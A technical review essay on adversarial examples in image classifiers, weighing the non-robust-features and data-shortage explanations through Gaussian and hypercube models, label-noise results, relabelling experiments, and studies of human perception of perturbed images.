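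That order can reverse in higher dimensions. The number of examples needed for robustness grows with ε²σ², whereas the number needed for random relabelling grows only with σ/ε. With 100 million coordinates, σ = 50, ε = 0.5 and 300 examples, the averaging classifier has practically no robust accuracy, but random relabelling of the same 300 examples gives an accurate new classifier about 99% of the time. So a shortage of data could by itself produce both the fragile classifier and a successful experiment with random relabelling. It could not make the experiment succeed with fixed relabelling, because the argument for budgets below 1 doesn't depend on the number of coordinates or the size of the noise.

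### What the theorems about networks assume

Some simple neural networks come close to averaging their training examples. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* relies on an earlier result about networks with one hidden layer. If the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and training runs long enough, the border between the classes is flat. This border depends on a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, and no example's weight can be much larger than another's.

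The paper then attacks this border within an ℓ2 budget and trains a second network on the relabelled inputs. The second network's answer for a new input z depends on the sign of a sum of two terms:

(weighted average of tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩) + ε · (first network's score for z) / (length of the first network's weighted sum)

The first term is the effect of the visible content under its new labels, and corresponds to the θ part of the Gaussian calculation. The second is the effect of the perturbations, and corresponds to the εs part, except that an ℓ2 attack perturbs inputs in the direction of the weights instead of their signs.

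Under random relabelling, the visible content mostly cancels out. For a new input that is weakly related to all N training inputs, the first term shrinks like d/N and the second only like d/√N, so with enough data the second network agrees with the first. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training examples, whose wrong labels then dominate. If the labels are not random, the two terms can grow at the same rate, and the theorem no longer determines which is larger.

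To explain why fixed relabelling succeeds, the paper assumes in an appendix that each input is the sum of a robust part and a non-robust part, and that an ordinarily trained classifier uses only the non-robust part. The visible content then has little influence on the second network. A similar assumption would let fixed relabelling succeed in the Gaussian model. At ε = 0.5, a learner that used only the component along s would fit the relabelled data with about four errors in a trillion and be 99.92% accurate on clean inputs. But it would have to ignore θ, which is by far the clearest pattern in its training data. The word "cannot" is therefore too strong if it covers every possible learner, but a learner that succeeded would need a preference that a shortage of data does not explain.

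The theorem's requirement that inputs be nearly at right angles to each other also limits where it applies. In the worked case, two inputs of the same class share θ, so their inner product is about 10,000, while each has a squared length of about 260,000. The theorem's condition then holds for at most about eight examples. The condition also limits the ℓ2 budget to the order of √(d/N), which shrinks as the training set grows.

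Kumano and colleagues removed both restrictions by assuming a very wide network, whose internal parameters hardly change during training. Their main theorem uses a loss that gives every example equal weight in training, however well the network already classifies it, which is close to averaging. The targets are again random. The two networks agree on an input if their main terms are both large enough there and have the same sign. A larger training set or a larger budget helps to satisfy these conditions, but neither guarantees success.

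They also tested networks on data very similar to the worked case. The two class means are +0.3 and −0.3 in every coordinate, and the noise has size 1. One set-up has 5,000 coordinates, 10,000 examples and an ℓ2 budget of 0.7, which is about 0.01 per coordinate. The experiment worked better with more coordinates, as their theorem predicts. The Gaussian calculation also predicts success here, because the attack adds 0.01 per coordinate in the right direction, while imperfect cancellation typically leaves 0.003.

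Random relabelling succeeds here without a shortage of data, since 10,000 examples are far more than a robust classifier needs for this task. It also succeeds without non-robust features in the intended sense, because the classes differ only by a shift 30 times larger than the adversary's change. Since random relabelling can succeed when neither cause is present, its success on photographs is poor evidence for either explanation.

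The second network can also agree with the first without learning anything true. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* trained a network on 1,000 inputs of random noise with random labels. It then trained a second network only on 10,000 new noise inputs, each adversarially changed and labelled with the class the change targeted. The second network assigned the original random labels to 99% of the first network's 1,000 inputs. As with Wallace's 32 points, it had recovered what the first network had memorized.

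The same paper repeated the experiment on real image collections. Its random targets never equal the true class, and one of its attacks may change only a few pixels (10 on MNIST, 35 on Fashion-MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10) but by any amount:

| Attack and relabelling | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Few pixels, fixed | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |
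| ℓ2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| ℓ2, fixed | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| ℓ∞, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| ℓ∞, fixed | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |

Fixed relabelling gives the lower accuracy in every pair, as expected if the visible content pulls the network towards the wrong labels. With the few-pixel attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the visible content completely outweighs the perturbations, as it does in the Gaussian model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with fixed relabelling stays above the 10% expected from guessing under all three attacks, which a shortage of data in the Gaussian model cannot reproduce.

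### Training against an adversary that is too strong

In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) studied linear classifiers trained on Gaussian inputs that an adversary had moved past the opposite class's mean. The classifiers still reached nearly the highest possible accuracy on clean inputs. This result might seem to show that a learner can use adversarial inputs however far the adversary moves them.

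Hayes used adversarial training, so each altered input keeps its true label. If the adversary always attacked the same classifier, with s equal to θ, the training inputs would have mean y(1 − ε)θ, and for ε above 1 the learner would get the two classes the wrong way round. Fixed relabelling uses the same altered inputs with the labels swapped, so at any given budget the learner can get the right direction from only one of the two labellings.

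Hayes's learner escapes because the adversary attacks the current classifier at every step and changes direction whenever a weight changes sign. Suppose a coordinate has class mean μ, and the learner moves its weight by a step size η times the average pull of the data. A positive weight changes by η(μ − ε), so it declines slowly when ε is a little larger than μ. A negative weight changes by η(μ + ε), so it jumps back up. In Hayes's example, μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5. A weight just above zero falls to about −0.25, jumps to 1, and then declines through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to where it began. It is positive at five of the six steps, so a learner that stops at a random moment will probably have the right sign.

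In general, the rises and falls balance when the weight is positive for a share 1/2 + μ/(2ε) of the time. This share is always above one half, but approaches it as the adversary gets stronger. In Hayes's tests with 100 coordinates, classifiers reached perfect test accuracy at budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times the class mean. At 10 times the mean, accuracy was between 80% and 90% with two of the three loss functions, and swung between 0% and 100% during training with the third.

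These tests measure accuracy on clean inputs, and no classifier is robust at such budgets. The result therefore does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who allowed for an adversary this strong. Hayes presents it as a warning about simple models. When he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the same way, with ℓ∞ budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, its test accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing.

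### A budget where the claim fails

The disputed passage still has one gap after this calculation. Fixed relabelling fails for every budget below 1, but a robust classifier can still exist at budgets above 1 if the entries of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose θ is of this kind, and the attacked classifier has unlimited data and uses θ itself as its weights, which is the most accurate choice for clean inputs. The attack adds ε to each coordinate in the direction of the target, and the average entry of θ has an absolute value of 0.80. The altered inputs therefore favour the target once 0.80ε exceeds 1, which happens at about ε = 1.25. A robust classifier, by contrast, can ignore the small entries and rely on the large ones:

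| Budget ε | Best possible robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the classifier that uses θ | Clean accuracy after fixed relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 99.997% | nearly 0% |
| 1.25 | nearly 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 1.5 | 99.999% | 0.004% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 98% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |

In the Gaussian model at ε = 1.5, an almost perfectly robust classifier exists, yet a new learner trained on adversarial inputs labelled with the opposite class still classifies clean inputs almost perfectly. The claim of Ilyas and colleagues therefore does not hold for every budget in this model.

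The counterexample does not support the data-shortage explanation, though. The attacked classifier already uses the exact θ, so more data would not make it more robust. It is fragile because it uses thousands of coordinates with small entries, and these non-robust features are why fixed relabelling succeeds at this budget. When the attacked classifier is trained on only one example of the same data, its signs are so unreliable that fixed relabelling starts to work only at about ε = 6.4, where no classifier can do better than chance.

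## Can both explanations be true of the same data?

Ilyas and colleagues thought both explanations could be true of the same data. They expected robust training to need more data because it discards the non-robust features, but they give no proof of this, and the Gaussian model does not work that way. In the worked case, the ideal robust classifier and the most accurate classifier both use θ as their weights. Robust training therefore has no feature to discard, yet averaging needs about ten examples instead of one.

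Whether discarding a feature raises the number of examples a learner needs depends on how hard the remaining features are to learn. If they are simple, a robust learner may need hardly more examples than an ordinary one. Prach and Lampert constructed a case where the remaining features are as hard to learn as possible.

### A label written twice

In this construction, an input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, so they identify one of the 2^(d−1) corners of a hypercube. A function φ assigns a label to every corner, with no pattern. The last coordinate is a small-scale copy of the label, equal to +δ for class +1 and −δ for class −1, where δ is a small number such as 0.01.

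A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right on clean inputs. Even a learner that doesn't know which coordinate to use needs only about a dozen examples to rule out the others. But an adversary with a budget just above δ can flip that coordinate's sign and fool the classifier every time.

A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It ignores the last coordinate, rounds each of the others to +1 or −1, and looks up φ for that corner. No change smaller than 1 can affect its answer, so for δ = 0.01 it withstands changes up to a hundred times larger than the one that fools the first classifier.

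The hard part is learning φ. Prach and Lampert set d to 7 more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples, rounded up. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, that gives 23 coordinates and 2²², or about 4.2 million, corners. The adversary can set the last coordinate to zero, so that the learner must predict the label from the corner alone. If that corner occurred in the training set, we can assume the learner has stored its label. If not, the training set contains no information about it, because φ has no pattern, and any answer is right half the time. The 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners, so the average robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is at most 1.2% plus half of 98.8%, or 50.6%.

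A learner that memorized corners would need about 16 million examples to reach 99% robust accuracy, and each additional coordinate would double that number. This is an extreme form of how Ilyas and colleagues proposed to reconcile the two explanations. An ordinary learner has to find out which of 23 coordinates to read, while a robust learner has to learn millions of separate labels, at most one from each example.

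Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are always enough if the inputs lie between 0 and 1 in each coordinate and some classifier is robust at twice the intended ℓ∞ budget. The learner only has to give each input the label of the nearest training example. For 3,072 coordinates and a classifier that is robust at 8/255, their formula gives about 10⁴⁶²⁵ examples. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than the formula assumes. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions, based on how the distance to the nearest picture shrinks as the collection grows. Even then, the nearest-example method would need at least 10³¹ pictures to find a neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

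Like the lower bound for the Gaussian model, the hypercube theorem averages over all problems of its kind, and nearly all of those have no structure. If the label were the first large coordinate, about a dozen examples would be enough for robust learning too. Nobody believes that the visible content of photographs is as patternless as φ. The theorem therefore proves that a very large gap is possible, but does not establish how large the gap is for photographs.

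### Relabelling on the hypercube

Prach and Lampert did not try the relabelling experiment on their construction, but we can work it out by hand. Suppose a classifier reads the last coordinate, and we attack it with a budget of 2δ, or 0.02. Before the attack, an input at corner c has last coordinate δφ(c) and label φ(c). The attack changes the last coordinate to −δφ(c) and leaves the large coordinates unchanged. Under fixed relabelling, the new label is −φ(c).

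In the relabelled data, the sign of the last coordinate still matches the label. A new learner that finds this rule will classify every clean input correctly. A learner could also fit the relabelled data by memorizing the opposite of φ at every corner. It would then get clean inputs wrong, much as a learner in the Gaussian model does when it associates the visible content with the wrong labels.

On the hypercube, however, a shortage of data excludes the second rule. The relabelled data look exactly like ordinary data from another problem of the same kind, with −φ in place of φ. The training data don't determine the label of a corner that is missing from them. To be accurate on every problem in the family, a learner must predict +1 at such a corner when the last coordinate is positive and −1 when it is negative, which is also correct for the clean input at that corner. With 50,000 examples,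 at least 98.8% of the corners are missing from the training set. So any learner that is always accurate after ordinary training on these problems will be at least 98.8% accurate on clean inputs after fixed relabelling.

In the hypercube model, the adversary is weak and a perfectly robust classifier exists, but there are too few examples to learn it. Adversarial inputs still work as training examples of the opposite class. Ilyas and colleagues made their claim about the Gaussian model, where it holds for the budgets that Schmidt and colleagues studied, so the hypercube is not a counterexample. But the claim does not extend to every model of data shortage, so the success of fixed relabelling on photographs cannot rule out a shortage of photographs.

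A supporter of Ilyas and colleagues' account could fairly reply that the last coordinate is a clear example of a non-robust feature. The same device appears in earlier theoretical work. Bubeck and colleagues, for example, hid a faint copy of the label in each input to show that robust learning can be computationally hard, and Ilyas and colleagues described this as an implicit use of non-robust features.

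Both descriptions of the hypercube are correct because they explain different failures. Ordinary training produces a fragile classifier because the last coordinate is a faint but reliable feature. Unlimited data would not necessarily change that, since reading this coordinate remains perfectly accurate and is much simpler than memorizing φ. Adversarial training prevents the classifier from relying on the last coordinate, but then fails because there are too few examples to learn φ. A robust classifier requires both adversarial training and far more data.

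### Fragile with unlimited data

Ilyas and colleagues also have a Gaussian example in which a shortage of data is not a factor. Unlike the model of Schmidt and colleagues, it lets the noise be larger in some directions than in others. The learner estimates the class means and the noise by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. With unlimited data it finds the true values, and Ilyas and colleagues calculate how vulnerable it is to adversarial examples at that point.

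Instead of a fixed budget, their adversary pays a price C for the size of its changes. If the noise has variance s₁, s₂, … in the different directions, the adversary increases the learner's loss by

sum over i of [ ( C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1) )² − 1 ]

For a given total variance, this increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, the increase is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, it is about 36, mostly because of the direction with the smaller variance. Ilyas and colleagues call this a misalignment between two measures of distance. A step of a given length uses the same amount of the adversary's budget in any direction, but the classifier gives it more weight in directions where the data vary less.

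An example with two coordinates shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose the class means are ±1 in coordinate A, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and ±0.1 in coordinate B, with noise of standard deviation 0.02. B is more reliable despite its smaller means, because they are five standard deviations from zero and A's are only two. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 4 for A and 250 for B. It makes fewer than one error in 20 million on clean inputs. But an adversary who can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.2 can push B well past zero, so the classifier's robust accuracy is only about 0.005%. A classifier that uses only A has a standard accuracy of 97.7% and a robust accuracy of 94.5%. The classifier that uses both coordinates already has the exact means and variances, so more examples could not improve it.

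Ilyas and colleagues also show that, for small budgets, robust training in their model finds the true means but overestimates the noise in every direction, proportionally most where the real noise is smallest. The resulting classifier gives less weight to faint, precise coordinates like B.

Fixed relabelling succeeds in this case too. The attack moves B from the old class's mean to the target's and barely changes A. A new learner trained on the relabelled inputs learns weights of about −4 on A and 250 on B. The weight on A has the wrong sign, but B outweighs A, and accuracy on clean inputs is 99.995%. The failure of fixed relabelling in the original worked case therefore depended on the noise being equal in all coordinates.

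| Model | Too few examples for robust learning? | Would ordinary training become robust with unlimited data? | Fixed relabelling at a small budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal noise, one example | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Hypercube, 50,000 examples | Yes | Not if it keeps reading the last coordinate | Succeeds |
| Gaussian, unequal noise, unlimited examples | No | No | Succeeds |

In these three models, the outcome of the experiment depends on whether the data contain a faint, reliable feature. A shortage of data does not change the outcome.

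### Strong and faint directions in photographs

Prach and Lampert looked for the structure of their hypercube in CIFAR-10. They thought Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature was too general to reveal much about a dataset, so they used principal components instead. These are directions at right angles to one another, ordered from most to least variation in the pictures. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them. The first ones capture broad differences in brightness and colour, and the last ones capture fine detail.

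They kept some of these directions, deleted the rest from every picture, and trained two networks on what was left. One was an ordinary convolutional network. The other was built so that its outputs can never change by more than its input does, which makes its predictions easy to certify. The robust accuracies below are certified ones, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy of the ordinary network | Robust accuracy, training pictures | Robust accuracy, test pictures |
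|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

The 2,560 faintest directions hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy with them alone. They resemble the last coordinate of the hypercube, and the 16 strongest directions resemble its large coordinates. A robust network can fit the training pictures using only these 16 directions (up to 97% of the pictures if it trains without random crops and flips), but it does poorly on new pictures. When Prach and Lampert combined the two groups and left out the directions in between, ordinary accuracy was still 86%, while robust accuracy on test pictures fell from 62% to 35%.

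CIFAR-10 also differs from the hypercube in the directions in between. Without the hypercube's last coordinate, no learner with 50,000 examples can do much better than chance. But when we delete the 2,560 faintest directions of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network still reaches 91% accuracy, and the robust network loses only one percentage point. Much of what is visible in photographs can be learned from 50,000 of them, so the real gap between the two kinds of learning must be far smaller than in the theorem.

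Low variance alone also doesn't explain why the robust network failed on the faint directions. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical picture is at an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from the average picture. The faint directions hold 2% of the variance, which corresponds to a distance of about 2, or about 14 times the budget. A robust classifier therefore seems possible, at least for the training pictures, and the 9% may partly reflect how hard it is to train this kind of network on faint inputs. Low variance is a better explanation for the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance. Two pictures typically differ there by about 0.28, which is just the gap needed for robustness at this budget. The robust network did not get even the training pictures right, while an ordinary network reached 39% on the test set.

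*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds artificial data on a similar pattern, with strong robust features and weaker but more numerous non-robust ones. This data is closer to CIFAR-10 than data with a single faint coordinate, because the useful information in CIFAR-10 photographs is spread over many weak directions.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account more directly by trying to remove the non-robust features from the training set. They altered random CIFAR-10 pictures to match the internal representations of other pictures in an adversarially trained network. The training set that Li and colleagues later used was made the same way, but with an ordinary network. An ordinary network trained on Ilyas and colleagues' altered pictures had a robust accuracy of 48.20% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% after ordinary training on the original pictures. Both training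 sets had the same number of pictures, so the difference came from what the pictures contained.

The same experiment also shows signs of too little data. In a version that started from random noise instead of another picture, the network's robust accuracy at that budget was 77.33% on its training pictures, 62.49% on new pictures altered in the same way, and 48.27% on unaltered test pictures. The first drop, of about 15 points, is an ordinary failure to generalize, which more examples should reduce. The second comes from the difference between altered and natural pictures.

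Removing the non-robust features this way only partly works. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ budgets, the robust accuracy of the ordinary network trained on the altered pictures was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. More than 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 also clearly affected other copies of the network, so by their measure few of these attacks were bugs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust features themselves contain useful non-robust parts, which ordinary training picks out again. If so, there may be no fixed set of pictures that would make ordinary training robust, and the two kinds of feature are less separate in photographs than in the hypercube.

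### Fitting wrong labels

A classifier can also be fragile when the data contain no faint feature and there are plenty of examples. Nakkiran showed this with artificial squares the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. Each square is all white (+1 in every coordinate) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier that adds up the coordinates recognizes the colour under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. An ℓ∞ change of 0.01 then made it misclassify almost every test square.

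The noise explains part of this. Two white squares never differ by more than 0.2 in any coordinate, so an adversary with a budget of 0.2 can turn any white square into any other. If a network classifies even one white square as "black", all white squares are vulnerable at that budget. But the network already failed at a budget of 0.01, which must be due to how it fits the wrong labels.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues called the squares a "neat real-world demonstration" that adversarial examples can come from overfitting. But overfitting differs from having too little data in Schmidt and colleagues' sense, which is that no algorithm could learn a robust classifier from the sample. Nakkiran's network was robust after one pass through the same 10,000 squares and lost its robustness only as it went on to fit the wrong labels. This belongs under the fourth explanation in Bubeck and colleagues'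 list, that the algorithm is at fault.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that fitting wrong labels makes any classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples once the training set is large enough. Suppose N balls of radius ε/2 are enough to cover all possible inputs, and each label is wrong with probability η. With more than about (8N/η)·log(2N/p) examples, any classifier that fits every training label has a robust error of at least one quarter, except with probability p. This is because most of the balls that matter then contain a wrongly labelled example, and an adversary can move any other input in the same ball to that example. For Nakkiran's squares at ε = 0.2, two balls are enough, one for each colour, so the result holds with 99% probability once there are about 960 examples.

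For photographs, N is enormous. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that the theorem would apply to MNIST at a budget of 0.2 only with at least 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. They also prove that the bound cannot be much improved without further assumptions. On a sphere in d dimensions, a classifier can fit about 1.01^d noisy examples and still be almost perfectly robust to small changes, by making an exception only in a tiny region around each mislabeled example. In 3,072 dimensions, that would be about 19 trillion examples.

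Yet experiments with real networks show that random label errors reduce robustness with only 50,000 training pictures. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to the networks' inductive bias, their tendency to learn some classifiers that fit the data rather than others. They illustrate it with data on a line in a plane. A classifier could fit a wrong label with a T-shaped region that is narrow where it meets the line and wide just above it. The neighbouring points on the line keep their correct labels, but a small push upwards moves them into the crossbar of the T, where they get the wrong label.

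More data can even make a classifier less robust if it has to fit noise. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study methods that predict a number instead of a class and pass exactly through noisy training points. A larger sample puts more of these points within the adversary's reach, and the adversary can choose the one with the largest error. In a simulation with 80 training points and one input coordinate, the error of a method that smoothed out the noise rose from 0.072 to 0.158 when an adversary could move the input by 0.05. The error of a method that fitted the points exactly rose from 0.093 to 0.827. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also finds that fitting noise can make the error under attack grow without limit, even when the true relationship is robust.

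Peng and Yang's own formula gives reason to doubt, for images, their suggestion that exact fitting may be a key reason why deep networks are fragile. With n training points in d dimensions, many of those points come within the adversary's reach only when the budget is around n^(−1/d) or more, ignoring constants. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, that is more than 0.99, when each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1. With the 28 dimensions that Prach and Lampert estimated for CIFAR-10, it would still be about 0.7. As with Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, any serious harm at realistic budgets would have to come from how networks fit noise, not from the mere fact that they fit it.

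Human labelling errors also seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by human annotators, with about 9% of the labels wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while networks trained with the same share of random errors were clearly less robust. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few others near them, so fitting a wrong label for one has little effect on the rest. Networks trained on the original labels are fragile anyway, so wrong labels are unlikely to be a major cause of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

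## Is an adversarial input an example of the target class to anyone but the model?

A picture of a cat that an adversary has altered to make a model classify it as a dog could count as an example of a dog in three senses. A learner could find out about dogs from it, people could see a dog in it, or it could be a picture that might have turned up among ordinary pictures of dogs. A picture can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. For example, everyone sees a dog in a cartoon of one, but the cartoon would never turn up in a collection of photographs.

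The relabelling experiments showed that a new network can learn about the target class from many adversarial pictures, but almost nothing from Nakkiran's non-transferring ones. The remaining questions are whether people see the target class in these pictures and which of the pictures could occur naturally.

### What people see at small budgets

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) asked 38 people to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black and white noise, so people made some mistakes even on unaltered pictures. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and were designed to fool ten networks at once. As a control, the same people saw pictures with the perturbation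 added upside down, which hardly affected the networks.

People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, and the bias was statistically significant in each. When Elsayed and colleagues divided the answers by speed, the bias was significant only in the quicker ones.

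Elsayed and colleagues argue that their perturbations fooled people without changing the true class, because someone with unlimited time generally still sees the original animal. But a perturbation of this size may also hide part of the picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people were wrong on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

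Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, side by side. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to pick the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Always picking the more distorted copy could not give the right answer to both questions.

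Averaged over all budgets, people chose the copy that matched the question about 56% of the time. At 2/255 they did so 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Someone who noticed the target in one trial in 25 and guessed in the rest would also score 52%. The 2/255 budget is close to the one Ilyas and colleagues used for Restricted ImageNet, if the adversary spreads that one evenly over the picture.

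People are slightly sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but they don't see the target class. In a separate test, they rarely mislabelled single adversarial pictures, even with perturbations of 16/255. The experiment may also overstate how much an ordinary attack affects people, because Veerabadran and colleagues designed their perturbations to fool six networks together, even after rotation, shifting and resizing. Such perturbations are more likely to contain something that isn't specific to one network.

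The type of network also matters. In comparisons, people usually found perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, more like the target than perturbations from convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely.

A related dispute concerns images that are more obviously strange. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the labels that machines give to collages, television static and other images designed to fool them. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and machines, and it fell almost to chance when they controlled for which images and answer options were used. They argued that people mostly made educated guesses from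 superficial features such as colour. That objection is weaker against the omelette experiment, because both copies show the same object in nearly the same colours.

### Why attacks on robust networks look different

People respond much more strongly to perturbations made against adversarially trained networks than to those made against ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered pictures to people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of at most 30, or about 20/255 per colour value if spread evenly. When the perturbations came from a network trained to withstand changes of length 3, people chose the target class 60% of the time, against about 11% expected from guessing. Neither perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network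 nor blending in a real picture of the target class made people more likely to choose that class.

The share of people who no longer saw the original animal was similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The starting picture also hardly mattered, since people chose the target 70% of the time even when Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with a simple model. One input coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The others are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted only slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 of them and each mean is shifted by 0.03, their sum predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on them, and an adversary can fool it by moving each one 0.06 away from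 the label, which is tiny compared with the noise.

A robust classifier in this model uses only the first coordinate. To fool it, the adversary has to move that coordinate past zero, a change of more than 1. Anyone who looks at the inputs will notice, because the two classes visibly differ in this coordinate. Similarly, adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore. An attack then has to change larger structures that people also use, such as the shape of an ear.

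This explains why the attack must make a large change, but that change could still be meaningless to people. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, add a condition on its direction. An attack moves the picture in whichever direction changes the network's answer fastest. If the network is much less sensitive to changes that make a photograph unrealistic than to changes that turn it into another plausible photograph, that direction will be close to the ways real pictures vary. Srinivas and Bordt prove that Bayes-optimal classifiers have this property and find it in networks trained for robustness. They also find that too much robustness makes a network less accurate and makes attacks on it look worse.

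The budget matters as much as the network. A new network learned little about the target class from the attacks that Ilyas and colleagues made on a robust network, because the ℓ2 budget was only 0.5. Gaziv and colleagues call their budget small because random changes of that length don't affect what people see, but it is ten times the length of the changes the network trained on, which is enough to draw much of a new animal.

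### When a permitted change alters the right answer

If people see the target class in an altered picture, a classifier that gives the original label is arguably wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) first showed that this can happen within the usual perturbation budgets for MNIST. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiments.

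Their method does not use a classifier. For a given digit, it searches the training set for a different digit that, after a small rotation, shift or change of size, comes closest to the first. It then moves the first digit towards the second as far as the budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

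| Permitted change | Made by | Digits that got a new label from people |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it uses the original-label convention, under which the original label counts as right even when the digit has turned into another one.

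Robust training made this kind of error more common. Among digits altered within a budget of 0.3 so that people read them as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the new label to 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that budget gave it to none. Jacobsen and colleagues show the same problem in a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white. That step restored the original input perfectly in the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, but with real handwriting it can turn two images that a person would read as a 1 and a 4 into the same image.

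These results also show that the distances Yang and colleagues measured can overstate how far a digit can be changed before people relabel it. A change of 0.3 gave about a fifth of the digits a new label, although the closest two MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, which seems to allow perfect robustness up to a budget of about 0.37. People can see the target class in these relabelled digits even though MNIST lacks them. MNIST contains only centred, straightened and nearly black-and-white digits, so even an infinitely large version might not include the altered ones, as Tramèr and colleagues point out.

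More MNIST digits would not correct the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the dataset contains "overly robust" features, such as the number of bright pixels, which predict the label and barely change even when the image changes a lot, but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8. They are the opposite of non-robust features, which small changes to the image can alter. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but still less often than an ordinary network did.

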